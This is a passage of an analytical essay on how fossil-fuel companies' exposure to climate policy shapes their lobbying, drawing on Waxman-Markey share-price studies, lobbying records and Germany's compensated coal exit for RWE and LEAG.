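Peabody, the largest American coal producer, sells almost nothing but coal. Its customers are power stations, which can switch to gas, wind or solar power, and steelmakers, which have fewer alternatives. It went bankrupt in 2016 after losing many customers to cheap gas and borrowing heavily to buy mines in Australia. It emerged the following year with much less debt and continued to mine coal.

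An oil major such as Shell or ExxonMobil owns oil and gas fields, refineries, chemical plants and a trading business. Most of these businesses handle the same oil, so the company is less diversified than it looks. Natural gas is the important exception. Griffin and colleagues note that a gas power station typically emits about half as much carbon dioxide as a coal one, so limits on carbon can increase gas sales for some years. Gas therefore gives oil companies a replacement business that coal producers lack.

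Coal has the largest share of its reserves that is unburnable, but its owners probably don't lose the most money. Griffin and colleagues cite modelling by Bauer and others in which climate policy costs coal owners the least and oil and gas owners the most, because coal earns little profit per tonne. If the dollar loss determined how hard an industry fights climate policy, oil companies should be the strongest opponents.

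National oil companies and the states that own them hold most of the world's oil and gas. Many of these states have little other wealth and need oil income to pay teachers and soldiers. Semieniuk and Holden find the highest losses relative to national income in countries with large state ownership, including Norway and Russia.

The Gulf states are less exposed on this measure than the size of their reserves would suggest. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Iran would each lose less than $50 billion, compared with about $300 billion each at sites in the United States and Russia. Gulf oil is cheap enough to produce that it stays profitable at a lower price. The Gulf states also gain customers as expensive producers close, and even receive a windfall in the first year.

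This result depends on the fifteen-year horizon. According to Atanasova and Schwartz, Saudi Arabia's national oil company has more than 200 billion barrels of proved reserves, enough to last about 55 years at ten million barrels a day. At a discount rate of 3%, more than half the value of those reserves comes after year 15, and Saudi Arabia has reason to care about those later years because it will still need an income. Over a longer period, the producer states are probably the most exposed owners, though the producers with the lowest costs would be among the last to stop selling.

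### Decades of opposition, and some exceptions

The general record fits the hypothesis. Green writes that about two-thirds of emissions between 1854 and 2010 came from the products and operations of just 90 firms, which have obstructed climate policy for decades to protect their profits and assets. She adds that oil and gas companies have moved from denying the science to exaggerating their investments in clean energy. Green developed the theory of existential politics with two co-authors, so her account applies that theory and does not test it independently.

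Coal producers have generally been the firmest opponents of regulation. In 2015 Peabody went to court to stop the EPA from limiting carbon dioxide from power stations. In the same year Shell, BP, Total, Statoil, Eni and BG wrote to the United Nations asking for a price on carbon. HSBC had estimated two years earlier that these six companies could lose 40–60% of their share value. ExxonMobil and Chevron did not sign the letter, although most of their value also lay in oil and gas.

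Coal companies may have opposed regulation so firmly because they were highly exposed or because they had nothing else to sell, and comparing them with oil companies doesn't show which. The six oil companies all had large gas businesses, and a carbon price would help gas compete with coal. They also already faced a carbon price in Europe, so a worldwide one would have put more of their competitors under the same rule. DuPont had a similar reason to prefer a treaty on CFCs to an American law. The six companies also risked little by asking for a worldwide price, because hardly anyone expected governments to agree on one soon.

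The split among the oil majors is harder for the hypothesis to explain. ExxonMobil also sold a great deal of gas, so neither its reserves nor its replacement business clearly explains why it stayed out. Home governments, investors and managers' beliefs about future policy probably mattered. Exposure alone poorly predicts which oil company will support a particular rule.

### When lobbying increases exposure

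The hypothesis treats exposure as a cause of lobbying, but lobbying can also increase exposure. *Lobbying and Green Transition in Fossil Fuel Sector* (2026) examines listed American oil and gas companies from 2000 to 2019. In the year after they lobbied, companies increased capital spending by 5.8% and their oil and gas reserves grew by 24.7%, compared with companies that did not lobby. The companies that lobbied did not put significant resources into cutting pollution or developing green technology.

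An earlier version of the study, *Lobbying and Fossil Fuel Investment*, reported increases of 6.2% in capital spending and 16.4% in reserves, compared with 5.8% and 24.7% in the later version. Because the reserves estimate changed so much, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The later estimate for reserves also looks too large to be explained by the increase in spending. Some companies may have bought reserves from others, and a single discovery can increase a small company's reserves by a very large percentage.

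Companies planning to expand have more reason to lobby, for instance for drilling permits. The study addresses this problem with an instrumental variable, which is used to isolate changes in lobbying whose causes are unrelated to a company's investment plans. The method works only if those causes are in fact unrelated, and almost anything that makes an oil company lobby more could also affect how much it wants to drill.

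If the result is right, it is harder to explain lobbying by exposure. A company with $1 billion of threatened reserves that lobbies successfully and adds a quarter to them has $1.25 billion to defend the next year. A researcher who studies it then will see a heavily exposed company that lobbies hard, and may conclude that the exposure came first. The earlier version also reports that lobbying improved companies' financial performance but did not reduce their exposure to uncertainty about climate policy.

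Semieniuk and Holden warn that investors who expect a government bailout may keep financing oil projects that would otherwise look unprofitable. They calculate that compensating owners for the whole $1.4 trillion would cost most rich countries no more than 1–2% of a year's national income, so investors have some reason to think governments could afford it.

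## The Waxman-Markey bill and later tests on US lobbying records

The size of a fall in share prices after climate news means little unless one also knows how much the news changed the odds of regulation. Gamblers supplied those odds for the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as the Waxman-Markey bill after its sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The cap would have started in 2012 and tightened until emissions were 83% below their 2005 level in 2050, according to Meng's *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (2014). The government would have given away 60% of the permits over the life of the scheme, including some to energy-intensive manufacturers that faced foreign competition.

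The House of Representatives passed the bill on 26 June 2009. Its prospects in the Senate improved that November, when the Republican senator Lindsey Graham joined the effort. They worsened in January 2010, when the Democrats lost the seat that had let them overcome a filibuster, and again in April, when Graham withdrew. The Senate gave up on the bill on 22 July 2010.

Case studies like DuPont's involve only a few companies. The Waxman-Markey bill would have affected thousands at once, and hundreds of them lobbied on it.

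### What lobbying reports disclose

American law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports that give the amount a client paid and the issues they discussed. Lobbyists don't have to state whether the client was for or against a bill, and they report a single total for all the issues they list. If a firm spends $1 million in a quarter on a climate bill, a tax credit and a trade agreement, a researcher can count all of it as climate lobbying or only a third.

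The choice makes a large difference. Meng counted the full amount on every report that mentioned Waxman-Markey or a related bill, which came to $1.5 billion. In a later summary, *Political lobbying and climate policy*, he puts companies' spending on the bill at over $700 million, about 14% of all lobbying in 2009 and 2010. Much of the gap probably comes from counting reports with several issues differently.

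Lobbying reports also omit whether the filer supports or opposes a bill, which is a bigger problem for testing the hypothesis. A coal company fighting a carbon cap and a wind company asking for one would file reports that look the same. Researchers have to infer each company's position from other data, and have tried share prices, emissions and political donations.

### From betting odds to a firm's stake

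From May 2009 until the end of 2010, the betting website Intrade ran a contract that paid $10 if an American cap-and-trade system became law by 31 December 2010, and nothing otherwise. A price of $3 meant that traders thought the chance was about 30%.

Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion without the bill and $9 billion with it. If investors put the chance of the bill at 30%, the company's shares should be worth $9.7 billion in total. If the chance rises to 50%, they should be worth $9.5 billion. A researcher can't see the $10 billion or the $9 billion, but can see that the shares fell by about 2% while the odds rose by 20 percentage points. Dividing one by the other gives a loss of about 10% if the bill passes:

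effect of the bill on the firm's value ≈ unusual change in share price ÷ change in the odds

"Unusual" means what is left after allowing for the way the firm's shares normally move with the market. Meng calculated this for every firm listed continuously on the three main American exchanges. He estimated that the bill would have cost them $150 billion in total, or roughly 1% of their value. Different ways of allowing for normal movements gave totals between $120 billion and $190 billion.

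This comes closer than any of the other statistical studies to measuring a firm's stake. If investors are well informed, the change in share price reflects salvage value, replacement business and compensation. Meng could check whether it reflected compensation, because one condition for free permits was that energy costs or carbon emissions exceeded a 5% threshold. Firms in industries just above 5% energy intensity did about 6 percentage points better than firms just below it, so investors seem to have noticed who would receive compensation.

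(The compensation needed may be small. Meng cites a model by Bovenberg and Goulder in which free permits for 15% of past emissions would protect profits in oil and gas, and 4.3% would do so in coal. A cap raises fuel prices, so customers bear much of the cost.)

### How far to trust the odds

The method works only if changes in the Intrade price matched changes in investors' beliefs about the bill, and if investors did not systematically change their minds about other climate policies at the same time.

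The assumption about Intrade is the weaker one. Only 143 people traded the contract, exchanging 11,260 contracts over twenty months. One trader did 38% of the buying and another did 22% of the selling. These traders may have known less than the investors who set share prices, and a single large order could move the odds even when nothing had happened in Washington.

Meng tested this in several ways. He measured changes over two days so that brief distortions could fade. Using only the five main political events, such as Graham's arrival and departure, he estimated a loss of $160 billion, though with so few events the estimate is very imprecise. Leaving out days when either of the two large traders was active made little difference. He also got a similar estimate using only days when no small group dominated the buying, but just 9 of the 111 days in his sample qualified. These checks give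 some reason to believe the total, but much less reason to believe the figure for any one company.

The results by industry are also a little odd. Mining companies and utilities had large estimated losses that were not statistically significant, while hotels, banks and property companies had significant ones. A carbon cap would raise hotels' energy bills, but it is hard to see why it would hurt them more reliably than coal mines. Some of the estimated loss may come from other news. For example, the Democrats' loss of a Senate seat in January 2010 also endangered their health-care bill, and controlling for other climate policies does not account for that.

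### Why losers' lobbying looked more effective

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Meng and the economist Ashwin Rode combined the share-price estimates with lobbying records. They found that firms spent more on lobbying the more the bill would have changed their value. Firms on both sides spent heavily. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, lists General Electric and the California utility PG&E among the firms that stood to gain, and Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among those that stood to lose.

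Nobody can observe directly what the lobbying achieved, so Meng and Rode used a contest model. In such a model, each firm's spending changes the bill's chance of passing, and the firm stops when another dollar would bring less than a dollar in expected benefit. Researchers can then infer how effective the spending was. Suppose one firm stands to gain $500 million from the bill, another stands to lose $250 million, and each spends $5 million. To break even, the first firm's last dollar must have raised the bill's chance of passing by one in 500 million. The second firm's last dollar must have lowered it by one in 250 million, which makes that dollar twice as effective.

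Meng and Rode concluded that losers lobbied more effectively than winners, although the two groups spent similar amounts. They told Gabbatiss that losers might be better at organising, at finding out what a policy would do, or at lobbying on related issues, but that they didn't have the data to say which. Senate rules may also have helped the losers, since 41 senators could block the bill by denying supporters the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

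A possibility that matters more for the hypothesis is that managers fight to save their own jobs as well as the shareholders' money. A threatened firm would then spend more than its financial stake justifies. Contest models assume that firms spend only what is worthwhile, so in such a model the extra spending would look like a sign that the firm's lobbying works unusually well.

The difference between winners and losers may not be robust. In his 2014 version, which covered 234 listed firms that had lobbied, Meng found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' returns to lobbying. He presented this as support for an economic theory that predicts equal returns. The link between stakes and spending deserves more confidence because it appears in both versions.

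### The price of the lobbying

Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying as a whole lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. They used an estimate that the bill would have prevented $467 billion in climate damage worldwide, and multiplying that by the 13-point drop gives about $60 billion.

The $60 billion figure is an expected cost. On these estimates, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying, so it would be wrong to say that lobbying killed it. Meng lists other common explanations for its failure, including President Obama's decision to put health care first and the rise of the Tea Party.

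Rode summarises another version of the work, in which lobbying reduced the bill's chances by up to 12 percentage points, at a cost of $45 billion. The estimated effect on the bill's chances is almost the same, but the cost is a quarter lower because this version implies only about $375 billion of damage from losing the bill.

Rode also reports that firms earned an average return of more than 400% on their lobbying. emLab, Meng's research group, notes that these returns diminish, which may explain why firms didn't spend more. In the earlier example of a firm that spends $90 million to protect $1 billion, the average return is 900%, but the last million dollars barely pays for itself.

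In Meng and Rode's model, giving more free permits to opponents would have reduced opposition and improved the bill's chances. This is consistent with treating compensation as a deduction from the firm's stake. But if opponents receive the permits, firms that would have stayed quiet have a reason to oppose the bill.

### The cleanest firms and the dirtiest

Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, compared the greenhouse gas emissions of 1,141 firms between 2006 and 2009 with the spending they disclosed in lobbying reports that mentioned climate change or major climate bills. The relationship was U-shaped, as firms with very high or very low emissions spent the most and firms in between spent the least. Clean firms would have no reason to lobby if the only aim were to protect assets from regulation, so the result suggests that firms have other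 motives too.

The five largest spenders in 2008 show both ends of the U:

| Company | Climate lobbying, 2008 | Emissions (million tonnes) | Spending per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | $29.0 million | 306 | $0.09 |
| PG&E | $27.3 million | 4.3 | $6.40 |
| General Electric | $18.7 million | 28.6 | $0.65 |
| Southern Company | $14.0 million | 165 | $0.08 |
| General Motors | $13.1 million | 66.1 | $0.20 |

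Southern Company and PG&E both sell electricity. If PG&E had lobbied at Southern's rate per tonne, it would have spent less than $400,000. It openly supported a carbon cap, and in 2009 it left the US Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed one. (The amounts probably include lobbying on other subjects, for the reason given above.)

The U-shape fits the idea that the size of a firm's stake predicts how much it lobbies, and whether it stands to gain or lose predicts which side it takes. But Delmas and colleagues measured only how much firms spent, so they rely on other evidence, such as PG&E's public statements, for which side firms took. They expected firms in the middle to have little to gain or lose and to be unsure which side to take. Some of those firms may have lobbied little because they were unsure, which their assets would not predict.

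Electric utilities suit this kind of test because they sell the same product but burn different fuels. In 2016, Kim, Urpelainen and Yang studied them as firms that could expect to win or lose from climate policy relative to one another. Later researchers have also been able to examine which utilities lobbied on which side.

### Gaining from a rival's costs

Amanda Kennard argues that a firm may support a costly rule if the rule costs its rivals more. This argument applies well to electric utilities.

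Suppose two firms make the same product for $40 a unit. Customers buy 40 units at $60 and one fewer for every dollar the price rises. Each firm chooses how much to make, taking the other's output as given, and they split the market equally. A new rule then adds $2 to the cleaner firm's unit cost and $10 to the dirtier firm's.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $60 | $64 |
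| Cleaner firm: unit cost | $40 | $42 |
| Cleaner firm: units sold | 20 | 22 |
| Cleaner firm: profit | $400 | $484 |
| Dirtier firm: unit cost | $40 | $50 |
| Dirtier firm: units sold | 20 | 14 |
| Dirtier firm: profit | $400 | $196 |

The cleaner firm spends $44 complying with the rule and still makes $84 more than before. The dirtier firm cuts its output, which pushes up the price, and the cleaner firm takes some of its customers. In this example, a firm gains whenever its rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as its own.

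Foreign competition makes such gains harder to get. If a third producer abroad starts with the same costs and is exempt from the rule, the cleaner firm gains only if its domestic rival's cost rises more than three times as much as its own. If the cleaner firm's cost rises by $2 and its rival's by $10, the cleaner firm's profit still rises, but by 14% instead of 21%.

Waxman-Markey divided firms within the same industry. The aluminium producer Alcoa campaigned for the bill, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if it passed. The Colorado utility Xcel Energy opposed a state renewable energy rule in 2004, then discovered that it was harder on its competitors, and by 2007 was campaigning for a stricter one. Kennard also found that firms were more likely to lobby for Waxman-Markey when their competitors could expect high costs.

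Asset specificity still matters in these cases, because a competitor's costs rise most when it can't easily convert its plant. A test of Kennard's theory therefore requires the accounts of every firm in the market. If the rule in the example had added $10 to both firms' costs, each firm's profit would have fallen to $278 and neither would have supported it. Competition therefore best explains why an industry splits over a rule, and explains less when the rule would close the whole industry.

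### Exposure relative to competitors

*Climate exposure drives firm political behavior*, a forthcoming article by Baehr, Bare and Heddesheimer, tests the effect of competition on a much larger scale. They took twenty years of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, measured how much each call dealt with climate issues, and matched these measurements to lobbying records for more than 11,000 publicly traded firms.

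They distinguish three kinds of exposure: to opportunities, such as a growing market for electric cars; to regulation; and to physical damage, such as floods. Firms more exposed to opportunities or regulation than others in their industry were substantially more likely to lobby on climate issues, and spent more when they did. Physical exposure rarely led to lobbying.

In an October 2023 draft covering 2,215 firms, Baehr and colleagues found that opportunities were most strongly linked to whether a firm lobbied, ahead of regulation. This finding fits poorly with a theory in which threatened assets are the main cause of political activity. They explain that a subsidy or research grant goes to particular firms, whereas blocking a rule helps the whole industry, including companies that didn't lobby. The same reasoning suggests that a threatened firm should fight hardest when it dominates its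 industry, as Octel did in lead.

The type of exposure also affected where firms lobbied. Firms with opportunities tended to approach the Department of Energy, which funds research, while firms worried about regulation turned to the EPA and Congress. In the car industry, Ford and General Motors supported policies that would help electric vehicles. Toyota, which faced higher regulatory risk, lobbied to slow emissions standards.

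Earnings calls show what executives and investors expect, which may differ from what past emissions suggest. But a company can talk at length about a rule that threatens 1% of its value and hardly mention one that threatens half of it, especially if it wants to avoid frightening investors. A firm that has already decided to fight a rule also has more reason to discuss it. Baehr and colleagues found no matching increase in lobbying on unrelated subjects, which makes it less likely that firms that say more on these calls lobby more about everything.

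### Inferring a firm's side from donations

In *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024) tried to identify firms' stances, which lobbying reports omit. Their revised version of May 2026 covers US-listed firms from 2001 to 2025. Those firms filed 288,596 lobbying reports, about 10% of which dealt with climate. When a report listed several issues, they divided its spending proportionally among the issues.

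Leippold and colleagues then looked at the political donations of each firm's executives or lobbyists. The researchers classified a firm's climate lobbying as more likely to be against climate policy if these people gave mainly to Republicans, and more likely to be in favour if they gave mainly to Democrats. On average, firms that lobbied on climate spent $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it.

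The results by industry largely fit the hypothesis. Oil and gas companies spent about $262 million on lobbying against climate policy over the whole period, and utilities spent about $251 million. Utilities also spent more than any other industry on lobbying for climate policy. Utilities that depended on coal and gas lobbied more against it, while those that relied heavily on nuclear power lobbied more for it. Across all industries, carbon-intensive firms spent more against climate policy relative to their assets, and firms with more green patents spent more in support.

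Donations are only a rough guide to a company's stance, though. Oil executives may support Republicans because of taxes, or because most of their neighbours do. If so, their company's climate lobbying will count as opposition even when the company is seeking a carbon-storage subsidy. An oil company that wanted a carbon tax would probably be counted as an opponent too. Carbon-intensive firms would therefore appear more hostile to climate policy than they are.

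Leippold and colleagues used a language model to classify the minority of reports whose wording revealed a position. They compared their labels with these classifications, with company disclosures, and with ratings from InfluenceMap, an organisation that tracks corporate lobbying. The labels generally agreed with all three, so they are useful for comparing large groups of firms but much less useful for determining what one company wanted.

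Share prices offer some separate support. Leippold and colleagues found that shares in anti-climate lobbyists rose around the failure of Waxman-Markey and fell around the announcement of the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate spending law. Investors evidently expected climate policy to hurt these firms. Since 2010, each standard deviation increase in a firm's anti-climate lobbying has been associated with returns about 3 percentage points a year higher. Leippold and colleagues interpret the higher returns as compensation to investors for risk. If they are right, investors can learn more about a firm's exposure to that risk from its lobbying and emissions together than from its emissions alone.

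### Patient and impatient owners

A climate rule usually costs a firm money now and brings any benefits later. Finnegan and Meckling (2026), in *Fighting the Future*, argue that owners who want quick profits will therefore make a firm more hostile to such rules. Discounting could produce this effect if, for example, a rule would cost a firm $100 million today and bring in $200 million of new business in ten years. To owners who discount at 3%, the new business is worth $149 million now, so the firm should support the rule. To owners who want quicker profits and discount at 10%, it is worth only $77 million, so the firm should oppose the rule.

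Finnegan and Meckling studied American energy-related companies between 2012 and 2020, and they too inferred opposition from campaign contributions. Among firms that were similar in other observable ways, publicly traded companies opposed climate policy more than private ones, and companies with a few large owners opposed it less than those with many small ones. Firms that paid out more to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks also opposed it more. Finnegan and Meckling treat high payouts as a sign of short-term thinking. They found the same pattern when they measured opposition by lobbying spending or by membership of business groups opposed to climate policy.

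The result for large owners is a problem for the idea that an owner with most of its wealth in one firm will fight hardest to protect it. Patience may matter more than fear of loss, but a large shareholder may also have many other investments and so no special reason to fear a loss.

Their findings on index funds don't fit the argument about patience very well either. Firms owned by passive investors such as BlackRock and Vanguard opposed climate policy more, even though an index fund keeps its shares in a company for as long as the company stays in the index. These funds own shares in thousands of companies and can't supervise all of them closely, so managers may have more freedom to defend their own jobs, which would explain the result at least as well.

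Finnegan and Meckling's argument applies best to firms that can eventually earn money from cleaner products. Impatience could have the opposite effect on coal and oil companies without that prospect. Much of what a strict climate rule would destroy is profit from reserves they would sell decades from now, and impatient owners place little value on that profit, so they should see a smaller loss.

### Assets that cannot move

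In *Firm Responses to Climate Change*, Gazmararian and Milner (2023) studied firms threatened by climate change itself. For example, a warehouse in a city that is becoming dangerously hot loses value if governments fail to act. Gazmararian and Milner mapped 6.6 million workplaces in the United States, used economic models to estimate where warming would do the most damage, and tracked the lobbying of 1,650 listed firms from 1999 to 2022.

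After extreme heat, firms that faced future damage spent more on climate lobbying, but other firms did not. Lobbying on unrelated matters such as alcohol and Medicaid did not increase. Gazmararian and Milner believe the heat led managers to expect the damage sooner.

The increase was largest among firms with a lot of property, plant and equipment, which they could not easily move. Gazmararian and Milner connect this to Hirschman's argument that those who can't leave are more likely to complain. They found little sign that firms moved to safer places soon afterwards, although some may have done so later. In the antidumping study, which used a similar measure, firms with more fixed assets were also better at getting government help.

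This is probably the most direct evidence in the lobbying records that specificity matters, because among firms facing the same kind of threat, those with the least mobile assets responded most strongly. But an asset can be tied to a use without being tied to a place, or the reverse. An oil company can often ship a drilling rig to another country, though the rig will still be good only for drilling. A warehouse can't be moved, but its owner can store almost anything in it. The distinction matters here because heat threatens assets tied to hot places, while a carbon rule threatens assets tied to fossil fuels.

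The study also measures how much firms lobbied, not what they asked for. Gazmararian and Milner expect threatened firms to want both lower emissions and money for themselves. A firm that lobbied only for flood defences or disaster relief would raise the total without supporting climate policy. Baehr and colleagues' finding that physical exposure rarely leads to lobbying does not necessarily contradict the study, since most firms that talk about physical risk have not recently been through a heatwave.

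### Measuring what firms could recover

Emissions, talk on earnings calls and fixed assets are all proxies for a firm's loss after salvage value, and they can be misleading. Suppose a haulage company owns $100 million of diesel lorries, a power company owns a $100 million coal plant, and each emits a million tonnes a year. Under a strict rule, the haulage company could sell its lorries abroad for $70 million and lose $30 million. The power company might get $5 million for scrap and lose $95 million. A study based on emissions would treat the two as equally exposed.

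Share prices avoid this problem because they reflect the whole loss, but they don't show where it comes from. A 10% fall could mean that the firm would lose a tenth of its assets entirely, or that it would lose half of them and recover most of the loss through new sales. The DuPont case suggests that this difference matters, because a firm that expects large new sales may start to support regulation as soon as its substitute is ready.

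Meng left out trade associations because their spending can't easily be assigned to individual firms. He attributed only 5% of Waxman-Markey lobbying to them, but Delmas and colleagues estimate that the US Chamber of Commerce alone spent more than $60 million on climate lobbying in 2008. If diversified firms prefer to resist through associations, as DuPont did in 1980, their own lobbying reports will understate their resistance. Leippold and colleagues estimated this indirect lobbying and found that their main results did not change, but this required many more assumptions.

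In his 2014 paper, Meng related lobbying spending to each firm's gain or loss in dollars. On that measure, a firm that would lose 2% of its value can count the same as one that would lose 83%, so even perfect data would not show whether exposure matters. Researchers could test whether the percentage matters using Meng's figures, by comparing firms with the same dollar loss but different percentage losses. To find out how much specificity contributes, they would also need liquidation values, like those Kermani and Ma collected, for the particular assets the bill would have affected.

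## Germany's coal exit: what happened when owners were compensated

Germany offered its coal companies cash, whereas the Waxman-Markey bill would have given free permits to some of its likely opponents. In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038 and promised €4.35 billion to the two companies that owned most of its lignite plants. If companies resist regulation because it makes their assets less valuable, the payment should have weakened their resistance.

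### What the lignite companies owned

Lignite, or brown coal, holds so little energy per tonne that it isn't worth transporting far, so companies burn it next to the mine. A lignite plant can't easily buy fuel elsewhere and the mine has no other large customer, so if either closes, the other loses most of its value. Owners of hard-coal plants can import fuel from as far away as Australia, according to the European Commission's *Decision (EU) 2024/2418*, which details the German payments.

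RWE in the Rhineland and LEAG in the eastern region of Lusatia together controlled 90% of German lignite capacity when the exit began. RWE was the country's largest electricity producer and had many other plants, while LEAG was much closer to having a single line of business.

Thirteen of RWE's sixteen lignite units had opened between the mid-1960s and mid-1970s, and the company expected to have written off the cost of all but two by the time they closed. The plants could still make money because about three-quarters of the cost of mining lignite is fixed, so an owner that has already dug the mine pays little extra to keep going. The sites also have some salvage value, since a new gas plant can reuse part of the infrastructure.

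### The levy of 2015

In March 2015 the economy ministry proposed a levy of up to €20 a tonne on carbon dioxide from power units more than 20 years old. Each unit could have emitted 7 million tonnes a year per gigawatt of capacity without paying, falling to 3 million tonnes for the oldest units. In *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors’ Expectations*, Sen and von Schickfus (2019) estimate that less than 4% of hard-coal capacity would have had to pay, compared with 29% of lignite capacity and 41% of RWE's. They estimate that the levy would have cost RWE 18% of its profits.

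Industry, trade unions and politicians protested against the proposed levy, and in May the ministry softened it. Four days later the miners' union, IG BCE, suggested instead paying the owners to take six gigawatts of lignite plants off the market and keep them ready for emergencies. In July the governing coalition dropped the levy and chose a reserve of 2.7 gigawatts, at a cost of €1.61 billion.

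Sen and von Schickfus calculate that closing those plants would have cost RWE 5% of its profits without the payment, but left it slightly better off with the payment. The miners' union was asking the government to pay the mine owners, which is the same kind of alliance between workers and owners that Alt and colleagues studied in Norway.

The payment then raised questions under European state aid law, which restricts subsidies to particular companies. The German parliament's research service concluded that the reserve might break these rules, as the press reported on 14 August. On 14 September, the European Commission said it was considering a formal procedure.

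### What share prices showed

Sen and von Schickfus used this sequence to work out what investors had expected. Like Meng, they measured unusual changes in share prices, here over five days around each announcement. Investors should react only to what surprises them, so different expectations imply different patterns of price changes. The table compares these patterns with the average changes at each stage for RWE and for E.ON, another utility with some lignite plants.

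| | Levy proposed | Paid reserve proposed | Payment challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| If investors ignored coal rules | No change | No change | No change |
| If they expected no rule | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| If they expected a rule without payment | No change | Rise | Fall |
| If they expected a rule with payment | No change | No change | Fall |
| RWE, measured | +1.2% | −0.7% | −10.2% |
| E.ON, measured | +1.1% | −1.9% | −7.2% |

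Only the changes in the last column are statistically significant. The measured pattern matches the fourth belief, so Sen and von Schickfus infer that investors cared about stranded assets but expected the government to pay for them.

Share prices would also have held steady in March if investors had already known about the levy. To check this, Sen and von Schickfus looked at trading in electricity futures, which are contracts for later delivery. Trading jumped on the day of the first report and stayed high for a few days, so the levy did surprise some traders.

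Another explanation, which the futures market can't rule out, is that investors expected the industry to defeat the levy. They would then have ignored it in March, seen little gain in a reserve that left RWE about where it had started, and sold when it seemed that the reserve might fail and the levy might return.

The falls also look too large for news of a possible investigation. If the levy would have cut RWE's value by 18%, an average fall of 10% implies that the levy had become about 57 percentage points more likely, though debt would magnify any fall in the shares. Sen and von Schickfus acknowledge that disappointing earnings explain part of RWE's fall in August. In September E.ON fell by about 22% and RWE by 15%, although E.ON had much less old lignite capacity and no units in the planned reserve. Sen and von Schickfus checked for competing news and concluded that it did not drive their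 results, but E.ON's fall is hard to explain by lignite alone.

### The bargain of 2020

In June 2018 the government appointed a commission drawn from politics, business and society to plan the end of coal. The following January it proposed a phase-out by 2038, with negotiated closures for most lignite plants and tenders for hard coal. The government also considered closing plants without payment, but judged that this would interfere more with the owners' property rights.

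Germany's coal exit law of August 2020 set compensation at €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. Both companies signed a contract that included a clause against litigation. Owners of hard-coal plants had to compete for compensation in annual auctions until 2026. From 2027, the government could close the remaining plants without paying their owners.

The auctions were meant to discourage owners from holding out for higher payments. An owner that expects to earn €50 million before a forced closure gains from any payment above that, but if it asks for €80 million, a rival may win the money instead. If it waits until the auctions end, it gets no compensation. Germany told the Commission that auctions would not work for lignite, because two companies owned nearly all the plants and each closure affected the planning of a mine. The lignite owners therefore had much more bargaining power.

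The Commission opened an investigation in March 2021. It doubted that the plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years, and it questioned the 2018 forecasts of fuel and carbon prices. In December 2022, Germany submitted a new calculation for RWE that counted only the profits lost up to the end of 2026 from closing eight units by March 2025. Average electricity prices had risen from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022, so the lost profits came to €2.2 billion even over this short period. RWE's payment, spread over ten instalments, had a present value of €1.7 billion.

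The Commission approved the €2.6 billion payment to RWE in December 2023 because the plants were profitable and RWE needed an incentive to close them, Modern Power Systems reports. The amount had stayed the same, although it was first justified by profits decades away and later by profits in a few exceptional years. It may therefore be a better guide to what RWE would accept than to what it lost.

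LEAG's payment is more carefully designed. About €1.2 billion covers social costs and repurposing the mines, according to a report carried by World Energy. The other €550 million is for lost earnings, and the government can adjust it for market conditions, carbon prices and the final closure date. The Commission gave final approval in November 2025 (Reuters, *EU Approves $2 Billion Subsidy for German Coal Exit*, 2025).

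### RWE agrees to leave by 2030

In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038, without extra compensation. In return, two older units that were due to close in December 2022 could run for another 15 months while electricity prices were high.

The exchange looks very uneven. The three newer units, with about 3.1 gigawatts of capacity, each lost 105 months of operation, while the two older ones, with 1.2 gigawatts, each gained 15. If all five ran equally often, RWE gave up about 18 times as much electricity as it gained. At the 7.5% discount rate in Germany's calculation, the exchange was fair only if each megawatt-hour in 2023 earned about eight times as much as one in the 2030s. Either RWE expected little profit from lignite by then, or it wanted something else from the deal, such as the government's help in getting the €2.6 billion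 approved.

| Date | Rule | Payment | Owners' stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Levy on old plants | None | Industry protested |
| 2020–21 | Exit by 2038 | €4.35 billion | RWE and LEAG signed |
| October 2022 | RWE's exit by 2030 | No extra money, but 15 more months for two units | RWE agreed |
| August 2026 | Possible reserve until 2033 | Undecided | RWE still planned to leave in 2030 |

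RWE told the European Commission that without compensation it would not have agreed to close plants early and would have gone to court. This directly supports the hypothesis, but RWE had a reason to say it, because the Commission approves such aid only if it changes what the company does. RWE welcomed the approval in *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023).

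RWE is leaving coal much earlier than LEAG, which plans to run its last plants until 2038. Payment doesn't explain the difference, since RWE gets about €295 million per gigawatt and LEAG about €260 million. RWE's wider business is a plausible reason, and one of the few signs in this case that exposure to coal matters separately from compensation. Politics also differed, since Green ministers ran the economy ministries in both Berlin and RWE's home state of North Rhine-Westphalia when RWE made its deal.

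By 2026 the main pressure to keep RWE's plants open came from people worried about electricity supplies. The government was due to decide by 15 August whether to put the three newest units in reserve until the end of 2033, but it postponed the necessary review to the first half of 2027. In Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Energiewende*, the energy economist Manuel Frondel predicts that the plants will not close in 2030, because nobody will want to risk shortages and soaring prices. RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, said the company still planned to exit coal in 2030. Earlier in the year he had said it would hold plants in reserve only if the state covered the costs, including carbon allowances (dpa-AFX's *RWE plant weiter Kohleausstieg 2030*).

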